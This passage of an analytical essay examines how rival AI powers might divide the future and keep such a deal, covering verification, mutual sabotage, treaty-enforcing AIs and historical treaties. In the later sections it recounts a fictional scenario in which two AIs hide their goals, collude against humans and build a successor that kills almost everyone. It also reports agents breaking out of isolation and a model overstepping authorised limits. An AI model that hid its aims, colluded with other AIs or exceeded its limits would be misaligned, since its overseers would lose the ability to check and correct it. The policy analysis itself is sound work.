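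The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and concludes that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Burdette and Demelash's low estimate seems safer for now, because no leader has yet seen an AI system that plainly threatens the balance of power. But their judgement is conditional on scenarios that nobody has lived through, and it could change quickly if governments came to share the beliefs of AI forecasters.

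Commenting on RAND's version of the research in *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worried that people who advise governments face a dilemma. Explaining how powerful AI might become could make war more likely, but keeping quiet would leave officials unprepared. People who argue for dividing the future face the same dilemma, because they begin by telling governments that one of them may soon be able to take everything.

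According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI could increase the pressure to attack early, or it could make leaders reluctant to take a great risk against a danger they can't see clearly. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about which phase of the race is more dangerous. Kreps worries most about a long period in which states can't tell how far their rivals have got, and thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem, because it makes competitors careless. Fearon's two explanations for war partly support both views, since hidden information makes it harder to find a deal and a rapid shift in power makes it harder to keep one.

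Other proposals try to make an attack unnecessary. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a response to Hendrycks and colleagues, rejects threats of preventive war in favour of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to concentrate on surviving whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down. In the model, resilience keeps a lagging state's odds from collapsing, and a state that expects to be able to defend itself next year has less reason to attack this year.

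### How tempting it would be to break the deal

Suppose the two powers have signed an agreement that gives each 5,000 of the 10,000 units, and one later gets the chance to seize the other's half. It will have 10,000 units if it succeeds and 1 if it fails.

A side with logarithmic values scores 3.70 if it keeps its promise, 4 if it attempts a grab and succeeds, and 0 if the grab fails. With a chance f of failure, the grab scores 4(1 − f) on average, which is below 3.70 when f is above about 7.5%. A side with linear values gains as much from success as it loses from failure, so only a failure risk above about 50% deters it.

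Values that make a deal attractive also make betrayal less tempting. To a side with logarithmic values, gaining a second 5,000 units is worth less than a tenth of what it would lose by dropping from 5,000 to 1. It therefore preferred a guaranteed half to the race, and it hesitates to gamble that half later by breaking the deal. The governments most willing to sign would be the most likely to keep their word, provided they had told the truth about their values.

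The size of the share also matters. The table compares an equal split with the Nash solution for a side with a 90% chance of winning and logarithmic values, which gives that stronger side 8,850 units.

| How the stronger side values resources | Failure risk that deters it when its share is 5,000 | Failure risk that deters it when its share is 8,850 |
|---|---|---|
| By the logarithm | 7.5% | 1.3% |
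| By the square root | 30% | 6% |
| Linearly | 50% | 11.5% |
| By the square | 75% | 22% |

A side that already has most of the total has little left to seize and more to lose by breaking its promise. This is an argument for dividing shares according to power. An equal split would be harder to keep but safer to negotiate, because it removes the incentive to compete for a stronger position before signing.

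Deterrence also depends on how much a government keeps if its grab fails. If a side with logarithmic values kept 1,000 units instead of 1, only a chance of failure above 30% would deter it. If it went back to its agreed 5,000, no risk of failure would deter it.

All these figures include some risk that the grab fails. A side with a decisive strategic advantage would face almost no such risk. With a 1% chance of failure, a side with logarithmic values scores 3.96 by grabbing, so it breaks the promise, as does a side with linear values. Diminishing values therefore protect the weaker side only if the stronger side's advantage is not decisive.

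Forethought points out that a deal can be worth making even if it might not last, so the weaker side may still do well to sign. At even odds, a side with logarithmic values scores 2 from the race and 3.70 from a deal that holds, so it should sign unless it thinks the chance of a betrayal that leaves it with 1 unit is above 46%. A side with linear values that sees a 10% risk of ruin in the race can tolerate only about a 10% chance of betrayal. Both figures assume that signing doesn't lead a government to lower its guard and fall behind, which it easily might.

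### Whether the advantage would really be decisive

Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to doubt that AI could give anyone a safe victory. Fearon argues in his chapter of the 2025 collection that AGI will not make it possible to reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power in a first strike, or to build a perfect defence against its missiles. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead, and the attacker can't rehearse the whole operation in the real world. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly suggests that even an early superintelligence would struggle to neutralise an arsenal before the other side noticed and acted.

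Even a very reliable first strike may not remove the threat of retaliation. If a rival has 100 launchers, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving, at least one survives about 9.5% of the time. That is more than the 7.5% that deters a side with logarithmic values, if it considers a single nuclear strike as bad as total defeat. The chances might not be independent, since one flaw in a shared command system could disable every launcher at once. But an attacker who couldn't test its plan would also have to allow for flaws in that plan.

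A stronger side might not need to attack. It could keep to the treaty on Earth while quietly taking more than its share of the asteroids or the Sun's output, or it could grow until its rival's objections no longer mattered. A nuclear power can credibly threaten to retaliate against an invasion, but it can't so easily threaten mutual destruction over a mining operation beyond Mars. So even if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, the weaker side has reason to fear the kind of worsening peace he described in 1995.

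Sources differ on how likely the other side is to notice in time. IAPS expects that if AI went from roughly human ability to superintelligence over months or years, China would probably have time to notice and respond, though a breakthrough in algorithms could take it by surprise. Forethought is more worried, because a state might amass the key technologies in secret. Early warning could let the weaker side demand better safeguards while it still has something to bargain with, but it could also prompt the attack that the deal was meant to prevent.

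Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that a leader who thinks a rival is about to gain a disarming first strike may act on that belief even if such a strike is impossible. He adds that victims may struggle to identify who is behind a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination, which weakens the threat of retaliation. Uncertainty about whether its advantage is decisive restrains the stronger side a little, because it has to count the chance that it's mistaken as part of the risk of failure.

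### Whether the lead would come on Earth or in space

Much depends on where a decisive lead would come from. A superintelligence might give its owner control of Earth within a few years. If it didn't, the rivals could go on to compete for the Sun's energy in the solar system, and then for the rest of the galaxy.

The argument that one side could gain a decisive advantage in the solar system relies on machines that build copies of themselves. Suppose an industry that mines asteroids to make solar collectors doubles in size every seven months. A rival that started a year later would have less than a third as much capacity, and one that started four years later would need more than 100 times the leader's initial investment to catch up. A millionth of the Sun's output would give the leader 40 million times the power that humanity used in the 1970s. It could use some of that power to attack its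 rival's machines or keep new ones from leaving Earth.

At this growth rate, 99% of the final capacity appears in the last four years, so a rival might see nothing alarming for decades and then have very little time to act. A state could also pass off the early stages as ordinary mining, and thin collectors turned edge-on to Earth would be hard to detect. Such a late, rapid shift in power is dangerous in Powell's model, and it could happen long after both governments believed the contest on Earth had ended in a tie.

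There are good reasons to think that expansion on Earth would still come first. Machines that can build copies of themselves in space can presumably do so on Earth, where the materials, factories and customers already are. Any state with the technology would expand at once, since it would lose a great deal by waiting even a year, and the economy on Earth could grow enormously before it reached physical limits. An actor with much more capable AI might also defeat one with more energy. Almost none of the equipment needed to expand into space exists. Developing it would probably take a programme larger than Apollo, and a government could hardly hide it.

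An early lead on Earth seems more dangerous than one in space, but an agreement that covered only Earth would leave the weaker side exposed later. Industry in space would start slowly, so the two powers would have more time to agree on rules for it than they may have for AI itself.

### Promises without enforcement

Even if nobody can force the stronger side to keep its word, it might do so to protect its reputation. A state that breaks treaties finds it harder to make new ones, and other states may impose sanctions. Forethought argues that these consequences don't matter to a state that can win a decisive strategic advantage by breaking the deal. With that advantage, it would no longer need anyone's trust. Russia broke its 1994 assurances to Ukraine with far less power than that. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that no court could enforce a contract in which people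 and AI systems promise not to destroy each other, because the victim of a breach wouldn't be around to sue.

Reputation might help more before either power has a decisive lead. If the two made many small agreements during that period, each could learn whether the other kept its word when it could cheat with little penalty. But a government planning one major betrayal would have every reason to behave well until then.

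Domestic law is a weak restraint on a government that wants to break its promise. The US Constitution makes treaties part of the law of the land, but Congress can override one with a later statute, and in 2002 President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without asking Congress. In China the courts answer to the Communist Party, which would itself decide whether to keep the agreement. Law also restrains a government only as long as somebody at home can enforce it, and leaders who controlled a superintelligence that could overpower every foreign state might have little to fear from judges or legislators.

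The remaining safeguard is the leaders' own values. A leader with logarithmic values would gain little from the second half of the prize, and someone who already had several galaxies for every citizen might give up the rest just to avoid killing people or breaking a promise. This is a serious reason for hope, and it tends to be missing from economic models that leave out conscience. A leader with linear values would need a much stronger conscience, because keeping each promise would mean giving up billions of galaxies the leader wanted to use.

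Even so, the person who signs the agreement may not be the one who gets the chance to break it. Politics doesn't reliably select scrupulous people, and a successor might feel no obligation to honor a bargain made by a defeated party or a disgraced predecessor. The weaker side would need every later government to keep its word, because a single betrayal could be permanent. If there were a 1% chance each year that someone willing to break the agreement came to power, the agreement would have about a 37% chance of surviving a century, while reaching the nearest large galaxy would take about 2.5 million years even at the speed of light.

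## Ways to make a division hold

A division would be safest if no later government could ever break it with little loss to itself. Two powers can try to ensure this by growing at the same pace, staying able to damage each other, or opening their data centres to each other's inspectors. They can also build an AI to enforce the terms. That would protect the weaker side even if the stronger one changed its mind, but only if the AI did what its builders intended.

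### Growing in step

Retaliation protects a promise only if the victim of a breach is still able to retaliate. In Forethought's paper on early agreements, Moorhouse suggests replacing one huge promise with many small ones. The two powers would expand in proportion, keeping roughly the balance they first agreed on, and if one grew too fast or took more than its share, the other would respond. He gives three conditions for this to work:

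- Each side can observe the other's resources and strategic capabilities well enough.
- Growth is balanced, so that no single breach can be decisive.
- Both sides are patient enough to care about future cooperation.

Suppose the deal gives each side 1 unit a year, and each year counts 0.95 times as much as the one before, so keeping the deal is worth 20 units in total. A side that cheats gains 3 extra units this year, but its rival then retaliates and permanently halves its yearly income. Cheating is worth 4 units now and 9.5 later, or 13.5 in total, so keeping the deal is better. A government would cheat if it counted each year less than about 86% as much as the one before.

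If the same breach might also give the cheater control of everything, which is worth 40 units, cheating is worthwhile when the chance of total victory is above about 25%. More patience raises this threshold only to one in three, because victory lasts as long as the punishment would. For a very patient side with logarithmic values, the threshold is one in two. The second condition therefore matters most, and a decisive strategic advantage violates it.

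The less often each side can check on the other, the smaller the steps must be. *Introducing Plan A* gives an example in which one economy grows by 150% a year and the other by 100%. If they started equal, the faster-growing one would be 25% larger after one year and three times as large after five. A rival that noticed the gap in the first year could still respond. The AI Futures Project's plan tries to keep the steps small. Countries would use tradable permits for computing power to limit their growth to one doubling a year, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), and AI-driven industry would grow only in special zones that all the parties monitor.

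These limits work on physical things such as factories and data centres. A better algorithm could make a country's existing chips several times as useful without any new construction, and its rival might notice only when the results appeared. Proportional growth therefore needs some way to look inside data centres as well as count them.

### Staying vulnerable on purpose

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to leave themselves almost undefended against each other's missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two small defensive sites, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A country that could shoot down most incoming missiles might have been tempted to strike first and intercept the missiles the other side had left, so weak defences made both countries safer.

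Moorhouse thinks two AI powers might similarly want to preserve a way for each to disable the other's capabilities, though using it would mean losing its own. A power would then need a much larger lead before breaking the deal was worthwhile. By the earlier calculation, an 8% chance of failure would deter a side with logarithmic values and an equal share, but only a chance above 50% would deter a side with linear values.

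Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their version of this idea, the preventive sabotage they expect, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state's rivals could start by spying on its AI project, then corrupt its training runs through covert cyberattacks, and finally attack power plants or data centres. They thought AI projects were already vulnerable enough that this described the existing situation. They wanted governments to make the situation more stable by stating which acts would provoke which responses, and by building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

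Unlike a threat of nuclear retaliation, this threat has to be carried out before the dangerous event. The rival has to recognise a bid for dominance early enough to stop it, and such a bid is harder to identify than a missile launch because it may look like an ordinary training run for a commercial model. Repeated sabotage would also lead the victim to disperse its chips and bury them, and each act might provoke sabotage in return.

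The proposal also fits awkwardly with a division of the future, because it makes preventive attack a normal policy tool, and a division is supposed to make such attacks unnecessary. It rules out any one power having everything but doesn't set each power's share, so a power might sabotage growth that the agreement allowed. The two are compatible only if the powers first agree on shares and then limit sabotage to clear breaches.

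An AI agreement could keep data centres easy to destroy while making hospitals, power grids and the nuclear forces that guard against invasion as hard to attack as possible, so the whole country need not be vulnerable. Nuclear deterrence did the reverse, leaving cities exposed while keeping the weapons safe. A data centre can be easy to bomb and still be well protected against thieves.

Economic dependence is a milder form of vulnerability. European states merged their trade policy, their competition rules and, in many cases, their currencies, partly to make war between them less thinkable. Moorhouse suggests that AI powers could likewise centralise functions that each now performs separately. If one country made all the robots and the other designed all the chips, neither could easily run an advanced economy alone. This dependence would protect the weaker side until the stronger one could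 use AI to replace what its partner supplied, and superintelligence would probably make that possible quickly.

### Counting the chips

The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its Plan A is meant to make that possible between governments that expect each other to cheat. Such a deal relies on verification, meaning each party can check whether the other is keeping the terms.

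The plan starts with new chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories make them, nearly all in places where the US or Chinese government has great influence. The two governments would tell these firms to sell only to licensed customers and would send inspectors to check that they do.

They would then look for the chips that already exist. Most of these are in data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and sales records can help trace the rest. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of the chips. Each government would move its chips to licensed data centres, which the other could audit with monitoring equipment that would take a year or two to develop. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, estimates that the first equipment would cost a few billion dollars, and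 that later equipment would cost between 0.1% and 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

That leaves 1.5% of the chips, which a cheating government might use to build a dangerous military AI in secret. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Inspectors with a one-in-five chance of finding it each year would have an 89% chance of finding it within ten years.

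The hidden chips would become a smaller part of the total as monitored factories made new ones. If the world's computing power doubled every year, 1.5% would shrink to about 0.05% in five years. But better algorithms would make the hidden chips more dangerous by letting them do more each year, and a secret project can copy published methods. Plan A therefore gets most of its progress from additional chips, which a secret project can't copy, and deliberately holds back improvements in algorithms.

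A commenter on *AI 2040* asks what would happen if somebody discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence. If the American and Chinese governments both knew the method, each could run many such systems in secret, and inspections of large data centres would no longer protect either of them. The commenter thinks both might refrain for fear of losing control of the systems, but points out that each government would have to believe in that danger much more strongly than it had to when it signed the deal.

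Others in the discussion think this breakthrough is less likely. One estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power, which would make a breakthrough hard for a small secret group. Another would restrict the supply of chips much more tightly and accept that algorithms will improve slowly. This commenter guesses that the tighter limit might provide 15 to 30 years by itself. It would also leave fewer chips for either side to misuse if the deal collapsed.

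In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman objects to calling any such system trustless. He points out that each government would still have to trust the first declarations of computing power, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the rules for classifying activities and whoever settles disputes. It would also have to trust the other government not to use inspections for spying. His more serious objection is that monitoring can show whether a state has broken its obligations, but can't give it a reason to keep accepting them as technology, leaders and relative power change.

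Expelling the inspectors, as this objection describes, would be more dangerous than hiding chips. A government that did so could use its whole declared stock of chips, which could be dozens of times larger than anything it had hidden. Its rival would notice at once but might have months to respond instead of a decade. Verification forces a breach into the open, which helps the weaker side only if it can act on the warning.

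Kokotajlo, too, worries that the world's computing power would keep growing during the deal. If the deal then failed, the race would restart with ten or even a hundred times as many resources and go correspondingly faster. He therefore wants the data centres built under the deal to be destroyed if it breaks down, which would return both sides roughly to where they were before signing.

The proposal works only if someone can be relied on to carry out the destruction. A government that has just broken a treaty is unlikely to honour the clause requiring it to demolish its own data centres. It would be safer to build the new data centres where the rival could reach them, or to install switches that either side could use. Reversibility would then be another form of mutual vulnerability. Even a complete reversal would not erase what researchers learned during the deal, and it would restore any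 lead one side had at the start.

A deal like Plan A would need constant attention. Kokotajlo compares it to the Second World War, when American and Soviet staffs coordinated continually even though Moscow was spying on the American atomic bomb project. He imagines hundreds of officials in each government calling one another about the details. Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20%. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

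*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in 2025, shows one way the idea could fail. In one of its two endings, diplomats consider an international regulator and other joint schemes in December 2027, and both countries have already been working on technology to enforce them. The governments choose to do nothing, because neither wants to appear to give in and neither is convinced that the technology can guarantee the other's honesty.

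### Putting the terms in the hands of machines

A treaty-enforcing AI would carry out an agreement even against its builders' wishes. Moorhouse describes two ways of using one: each side could build its own, or both could build one together.

Each side could authorize its own AI system to retaliate. Once a rival has cheated successfully, retaliating may only add to the victim's losses, so the rival may expect the victim to hold back. It could not expect that of a machine that retaliates regardless. The Soviet Union built a crude version known as Dead Hand, which was meant to launch missiles even if a first strike had killed the country's leaders. An AI could be far more discriminating and answer a small breach with a small penalty. It would still have to interpret the evidence correctly. If two such systems together had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of mistaking an accident for an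 attack, the chance of at least one mistake in fifty years would be about 5%.

Alternatively, each side could give an AI the power to damage its own country's assets if the government broke the deal. Suppose a government holds half of 10,000 units and is certain it could seize the rest. For the seizure to leave the government worse off, whatever its values, the AI would have to destroy more than 5,000 units.

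A device that would leave the government with just 1 unit wouldn't have to be certain to work, because even a chance of it working would restore the risk of failure that a decisive advantage removes.

The difficulty is proving to the rival that the device is real. A fake would deter nobody, and the government that owns it would know it was fake. Even if inspectors examined a genuine device when the treaty took effect, a government whose AI later became much more capable might find a way to switch it off. The device would have to improve as fast as the AI it was meant to restrain.

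The two powers could build one enforcer together, which might be an AI-controlled military strong enough to deter either from breaking the deal. Such an enforcer has never been feasible, because anything strong enough to police great powers is also the most valuable thing for one of them to capture. Moorhouse thinks AI could change this, since the two sides would design the enforcer's motives together and could in principle make them easy to verify and impossible to alter. But AI systems can have hidden loyalties. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which a small group of insiders secretly instructs AIs to serve them while appearing loyal to everyone else, and a government's engineers could attempt the same with an enforcer.

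*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that such an institution could last. People forget or reinterpret what they agreed, and they grow old and die. Digital systems could preserve an agreement exactly by keeping many identical copies of the text and using them to correct errors. To apply it to unforeseen cases, the institution could consult stored copies of minds that understood what the founders meant, and restart those copies from the original whenever their views began to drift. In principle, this answers Tomasik's doubt about keeping a complex system's goals fixed.

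Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that if the world's main economic and military powers set up an institution like this and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its purpose for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They assume that someone knows how to give an AI the intended goals. Whether anyone should bind the future for so long is a moral question, but the technical possibility matters to the weaker power because a promise could outlast the governments that made it.

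Plan A includes a more limited version of this idea. Around 2040, once researchers were very certain that AIs had the right aims, governments would give the AIs the final say over a few of the most dangerous powers. Presidents and party leaders would still make day-to-day policy, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and would refuse any launch order given for no reason. This would bind a country's future leaders as well as its current ones.

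### When the enforcer has aims of its own

In *AI 2027*'s other ending, the race continues, and by 2029 the United States and China both have swarms of armed drones and new missiles. Their AI systems then propose a peace deal in which both countries replace their AIs with a successor called Consensus-1, whose supposed goal is for both nations, and everyone else, to flourish. The two old AIs design the new one and its hardware together. Under international monitoring, both countries ceremonially replace the chips that ran their old systems.

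The treaty is a sham because neither AI had the goals its makers intended. The two had been cooperating against humans since the previous year, and Consensus-1 inherits the aims of both. It waits until it is very likely to succeed, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

The arrangement succeeds completely as a division of the future between the two AIs. They have different goals, but they avoid a war, agree on terms and build a successor that neither can later take over. The governments wrongly believe that they are the ones making peace. Inspectors can confirm that each country has replaced its chips, but no human can check the new system's goals, because only the two AIs that built it can understand its design.

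This fictional scenario assumes that both AIs hide their aims for years. It still shows that, before a treaty-enforcing AI became too powerful to remove, people would need a way to check its goals without relying on the word of the AIs that helped build it.

Events in 2026 gave little reason to expect developers to meet this standard soon. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. In September, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

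Nobody built these systems to enforce treaties, and OpenAI discovered the second problem before releasing the model. A system with one narrow task might be easier to control than a general assistant. But an enforcer would have to stay within its instructions while being much more capable than any current model, even though two governments would have strong reasons to tamper with it. If it overstepped its limits, they might be unable to withdraw it the way a company can shelve a model, because they would have given it superior force.

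The risk a government should accept from an enforcer depends on what it expects without one. Suppose the weaker side has linear values, holds half the future, and values its own total victory at 1 and its rival's at 0.2. If there is a 15% chance that the rival will betray it and leave it with nothing, the deal is worth 0.54 to the weaker side. With an enforcer that prevents betrayal but has a chance r of destroying everyone, the deal is worth 0.6(1 − r). The weaker side should therefore want the enforcer only if r is below 10%.

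If a side hated its rival enough to consider the rival's victory half as bad as its own victory would be good, it would accept an enforcer with almost a 45% chance of destroying everyone. Hostility makes a dangerous machine look attractive because being ruled by the enemy seems worse than being dead. Governments on the worst terms most need an impartial enforcer, but their hostility makes them the least suited to judge whether one is safe.

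### A guard on every probe

Distance makes enforcement harder once probes leave the solar system. If a colony conquered an inhabited galaxy, civilizations in nearby galaxies might not learn of it for millions of years, and they would need millions more to respond. Each would also prefer to leave the burden of punishing the aggressor to another. Forethought's article cites an estimate that historical empires held together with communication delays of up to about three months. A message to the nearest star takes more than four years.

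The same delay would affect trade. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to use some of his resources to create pleasure, which Andy in the Andromeda galaxy cares about, and Andy agrees to run computer copies of Earl. From a distance, a computer running copies of Earl might look the same as any other. If Andy cheated, Earl would have kept his side of the bargain for two million years before he could find out.

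Punishment also can't undo the worst things a colony might do, such as wasting stars in a scramble for territory, creating suffering on an enormous scale, or setting off false vacuum decay. The article cites one estimate of about a 25% chance that false vacuum decay is possible to trigger deliberately.

*A nightwatchman on every probe*, which Forethought published in August 2026, therefore proposes preventing violations locally. It develops in detail an idea from AI 2040's supplement on space. Every probe that left the solar system would carry a superintelligent guard, which would keep a decisive strategic advantage in the colony the probe founded. The guard would stop new probes from leaving without a copy of itself, and would stop the colonists from seizing others' property, destroying the universe or causing astronomical suffering. It would have to watch large industrial sites and check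 how the colonists used their computing power. Colonists could also ask it to enforce their contracts, which would solve Earl's problem.

Under the proposal, two rival powers would each own and govern their own galaxies, but neither would have the strongest force in any of them, so keeping their promise to respect the border would no longer depend on what either wanted.

Forethought acknowledges several drawbacks. The rules would be locked in, so a broad code might prevent moral and social progress, while a narrow or easily revised one would let dangerous colonies evade it. The guards might receive updates, such as warnings of newly discovered dangers, but the expansion of the universe would eventually stop messages from reaching distant colonies.

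Identical guards would dominate every colony, so a shared flaw would be catastrophic because they could all fail in the same way. Using different designs would reduce this danger but make it more likely that at least one is faulty. If ten designs each independently have a 1% chance of a serious flaw, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is flawed.

The guards would also have to be extremely reliable. With a million settled star systems in each of 20 billion galaxies, there would be 20 quadrillion guards. To expect fewer than one failure among them, each guard's chance of failing over its entire working life would have to be below one in 20 quadrillion. *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggests that backups, error correction and mathematical proofs about software might eventually achieve reliability near this level, but no existing system comes close.

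Extensive surveillance might also make the future worse for people who value privacy or independence. Researchers at Forethought say they would probably oppose their own proposal if nobody could guarantee that the guards would enforce only the narrow code. They also suggest the guards could switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. After that, a disaster in one galaxy couldn't spread to the others, although a colony could still cause suffering within its own borders.

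The guards have to be in place before the first dangerous probe leaves, because a probe able to win a race for territory could outrun or overpower a guard sent after it. A slow probe that couldn't copy itself would pose little threat, but nobody knows exactly how capable a probe has to be before it becomes dangerous. Since a ten-year delay would put very few galaxies out of reach, two powers could wait for a trustworthy design, as long as neither feared that the other would launch first.

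### Shorter and narrower deals

If nobody can make a permanent agreement secure, the two powers could make a more limited one. Moorhouse imagines a deal that covers only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate again near the end of that period. He points to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica would be. An expiry date also limits the damage if leaders sign based on AI advice they don't fully understand.

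A short deal loses much of the value of a long one. Suppose two sides value resources logarithmically, have even odds of winning a race, and agree to split 10,000 units equally. They must renegotiate later, when one side will have a 90% chance of winning, but neither knows which side that will be. If they then use the Nash bargaining solution, the stronger side gets 8,850 units and the weaker side gets 1,150. Before they know who will be stronger, that prospect is worth about 3,190 guaranteed units to each side, compared with 5,000 under a permanent equal split. If the renegotiation fails and they race, the prospect is worth only 100 guaranteed units.

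The deal would also weaken as its expiry date approached, because cooperation through small steps relies on each side having future benefits to lose, and these would run out. Moorhouse warns that both sides might start racing for a better bargaining position before the deal expires, and that it might then unravel. A rolling term would help. If the deal continued until ten years after either side gave notice, neither would ever be in the last year without warning, though the notice itself could start a race.

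The powers could instead set a minimum share for each side that every renegotiation had to respect, and leave only the rest open. In the example above, a floor of 3,000 units would protect the losing side from the worst result. The floor would itself be a permanent promise, but the stronger side might be more willing to keep it because it would gain less by breaking it.

Moorhouse also suggests that parties to early deals could let a future AI model cancel terms that it judged badly conceived. This would protect individuals who signed away their inheritance without understanding it. In a deal between great powers, however, it would also give the stronger side a respectable excuse to leave, and each government would try to influence the model's judgement.

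Two governments could probably agree fairly easily on who gets the galaxies beyond the Milky Way, since few voters care about them. But a power that later dominated Earth could ignore that agreement. A narrow deal on chips, robots or launches from the solar system would be harder to negotiate but more useful, because it would limit the means of breaking any other agreement.

### What has to be ready before one side pulls ahead

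Nearly all of these devices need the consent of the side they are meant to restrain. That side will let inspectors into its data centres, leave its programme open to sabotage or give up force to a joint enforcer only if it expects to gain from the bargain. A government that already has a decisive strategic advantage has nothing to gain, so the devices must be working and hard to remove, not just agreed in a treaty, before either side has that advantage.

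The methods also become possible at different times. Inspectors could start tracing chips today, and the monitoring equipment might be ready a year or two after governments decided to pay for it. A joint enforcer would need AI that could withstand any attack by either power's AI and that nobody could secretly control. By the time such AI existed, one side might have used similar technology to pull ahead.

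Simpler devices would have to cover this gap. Plan A would use inspections and shared limits to pause AI in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the best human experts. Billions of these AIs would then spend around ten years working on how to make more capable ones safe, while guards in secured data centres and AIs from other companies and countries watched them for signs of trouble. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that he isn't sure a decade would be enough, and the plan would let the pause continue indefinitely if it weren't. But an indefinite pause would give hidden projects more time and require more governments to keep their word.

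Some preparation doesn't need a treaty. Kokotajlo now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He expects slower American progress to slow China too, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances. The United States could also develop monitoring equipment and let other countries examine it. Neither step would protect China from an American breakout, but both would shorten the time needed to set up working inspections after a political decision.

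The guard on every probe could come later than the other measures, because it isn't needed until somebody can launch the right kind of probe out of the solar system. Even a government that had won control of Earth could install the guards and give its defeated rival a share, though nobody could force it to.

A leader who intended to keep the bargain would have another reason to accept an enforcer early, because it would also bind their successors. Moorhouse is more hopeful than not that some combination of these methods could make a division last, but he warns that the most promising ones may seem too strange or untested to the officials in charge, who would have to approve them before seeing any of them work between governments.

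## What earlier divisions and promises between unequal powers show

No treaty has covered superintelligence, but states have divided unmapped lands, bargained over a weapon only one of them had, and given up arms in return for promises. The Treaty of Tordesillas, the Baruch Plan, Intelsat and the Budapest Memorandum each resemble part of a division of the future. In all four, the weaker side could still hurt or hinder the stronger one. It could hardly do so against a rival with a decisive strategic advantage.

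### The Treaty of Tordesillas

When Columbus returned to Spain in 1493, nobody knew what he had found. Pope Alexander VI gave Castile the newly discovered lands beyond a line 100 leagues west of the Azores and Cape Verde Islands. King John II of Portugal objected, and on 7 June 1494 negotiators at Tordesillas moved the line to 370 leagues west of Cape Verde. Portugal would own everything to the east, including lands still to be discovered, and Castile everything to the west.

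Six years later a Portuguese fleet reached Brazil, which juts out across the new line and would have belonged almost entirely to Castile under the old one. The reasons for the Portuguese protest are still disputed, according to *Tordesillas, Treaty of (1494)*, and some historians suspect Portugal already knew of land there. If two AI powers divided the solar system, one that had secretly surveyed the asteroids could gain in the same way.

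Under the treaty, which Project Gutenberg's *The Philippine Islands, 1493-1803* gives in English, a crown whose ships found land on the other's side of the line had to surrender it. Spanish ships could cross Portuguese waters, but only by a direct route to their own half. Because Columbus was at sea on his second voyage, an exception let Castile keep anything its ships found by 20 June in the last 120 leagues before the line.

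Checking the border was harder. The treaty gave the crowns ten months to send ships together to fix the line, with pilots from each side aboard the other's vessels. In 1495 they postponed the voyage until somebody found land near the line, and it never took place. Nobody could measure longitude accurately at the time. Even the length of 370 leagues is uncertain. The French national library's page *Jacques Cartier (1534-1542)* puts it at 1,600 kilometres, while other conversions give more than 2,000.

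This vagueness did little harm until both crowns wanted the Moluccas, the islands in today's Indonesia that supplied Europe's cloves. Portuguese sailors reached them in 1512, and Magellan's Spanish expedition arrived from the other direction in 1521. The Atlantic line implied a second one on the far side of the globe, but nobody knew where it ran. In 1523 Portugal proposed that each side send two ships to find out, and that neither send fleets to the islands in the meantime. Charles V of Spain accepted the survey but refused to hold back his fleets, because he claimed to hold the islands already. Both governments cited the same clause of the treaty to support their positions.

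In 1529 Charles, short of money, sold Portugal his claim to the islands for 350,000 ducats. Portugal would get a refund if better measurements showed that the islands had been on its side. Modern measurements show that they were, so Portugal paid for islands it already owned.

Spain then broke the new agreement by taking the Philippines, which the agreement had also left to Portugal. The friar and navigator Andrés de Urdaneta had told Philip II that the islands were on Portugal's side and advised him to find a pious pretext for going there, such as rescuing lost sailors. The islands grew no spices, so the Portuguese had not settled them and put up no effective resistance. In South America, Portuguese settlers moved far west of the Atlantic line, and in 1750 the two crowns agreed to abandon it.

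Still, the division roughly held for a long time, mainly because neither crown could easily take the other's half. World History Encyclopedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas* credits Portugal with the stronger navy and Spain with the potential riches of the Americas. Each had more than it could exploit, and Portugal cared most about its sea route around Africa. The breaches came where the border was easy to cross and the owner cared little about the territory behind it. Distant galaxies might be like the Philippines in this respect, at least at first.

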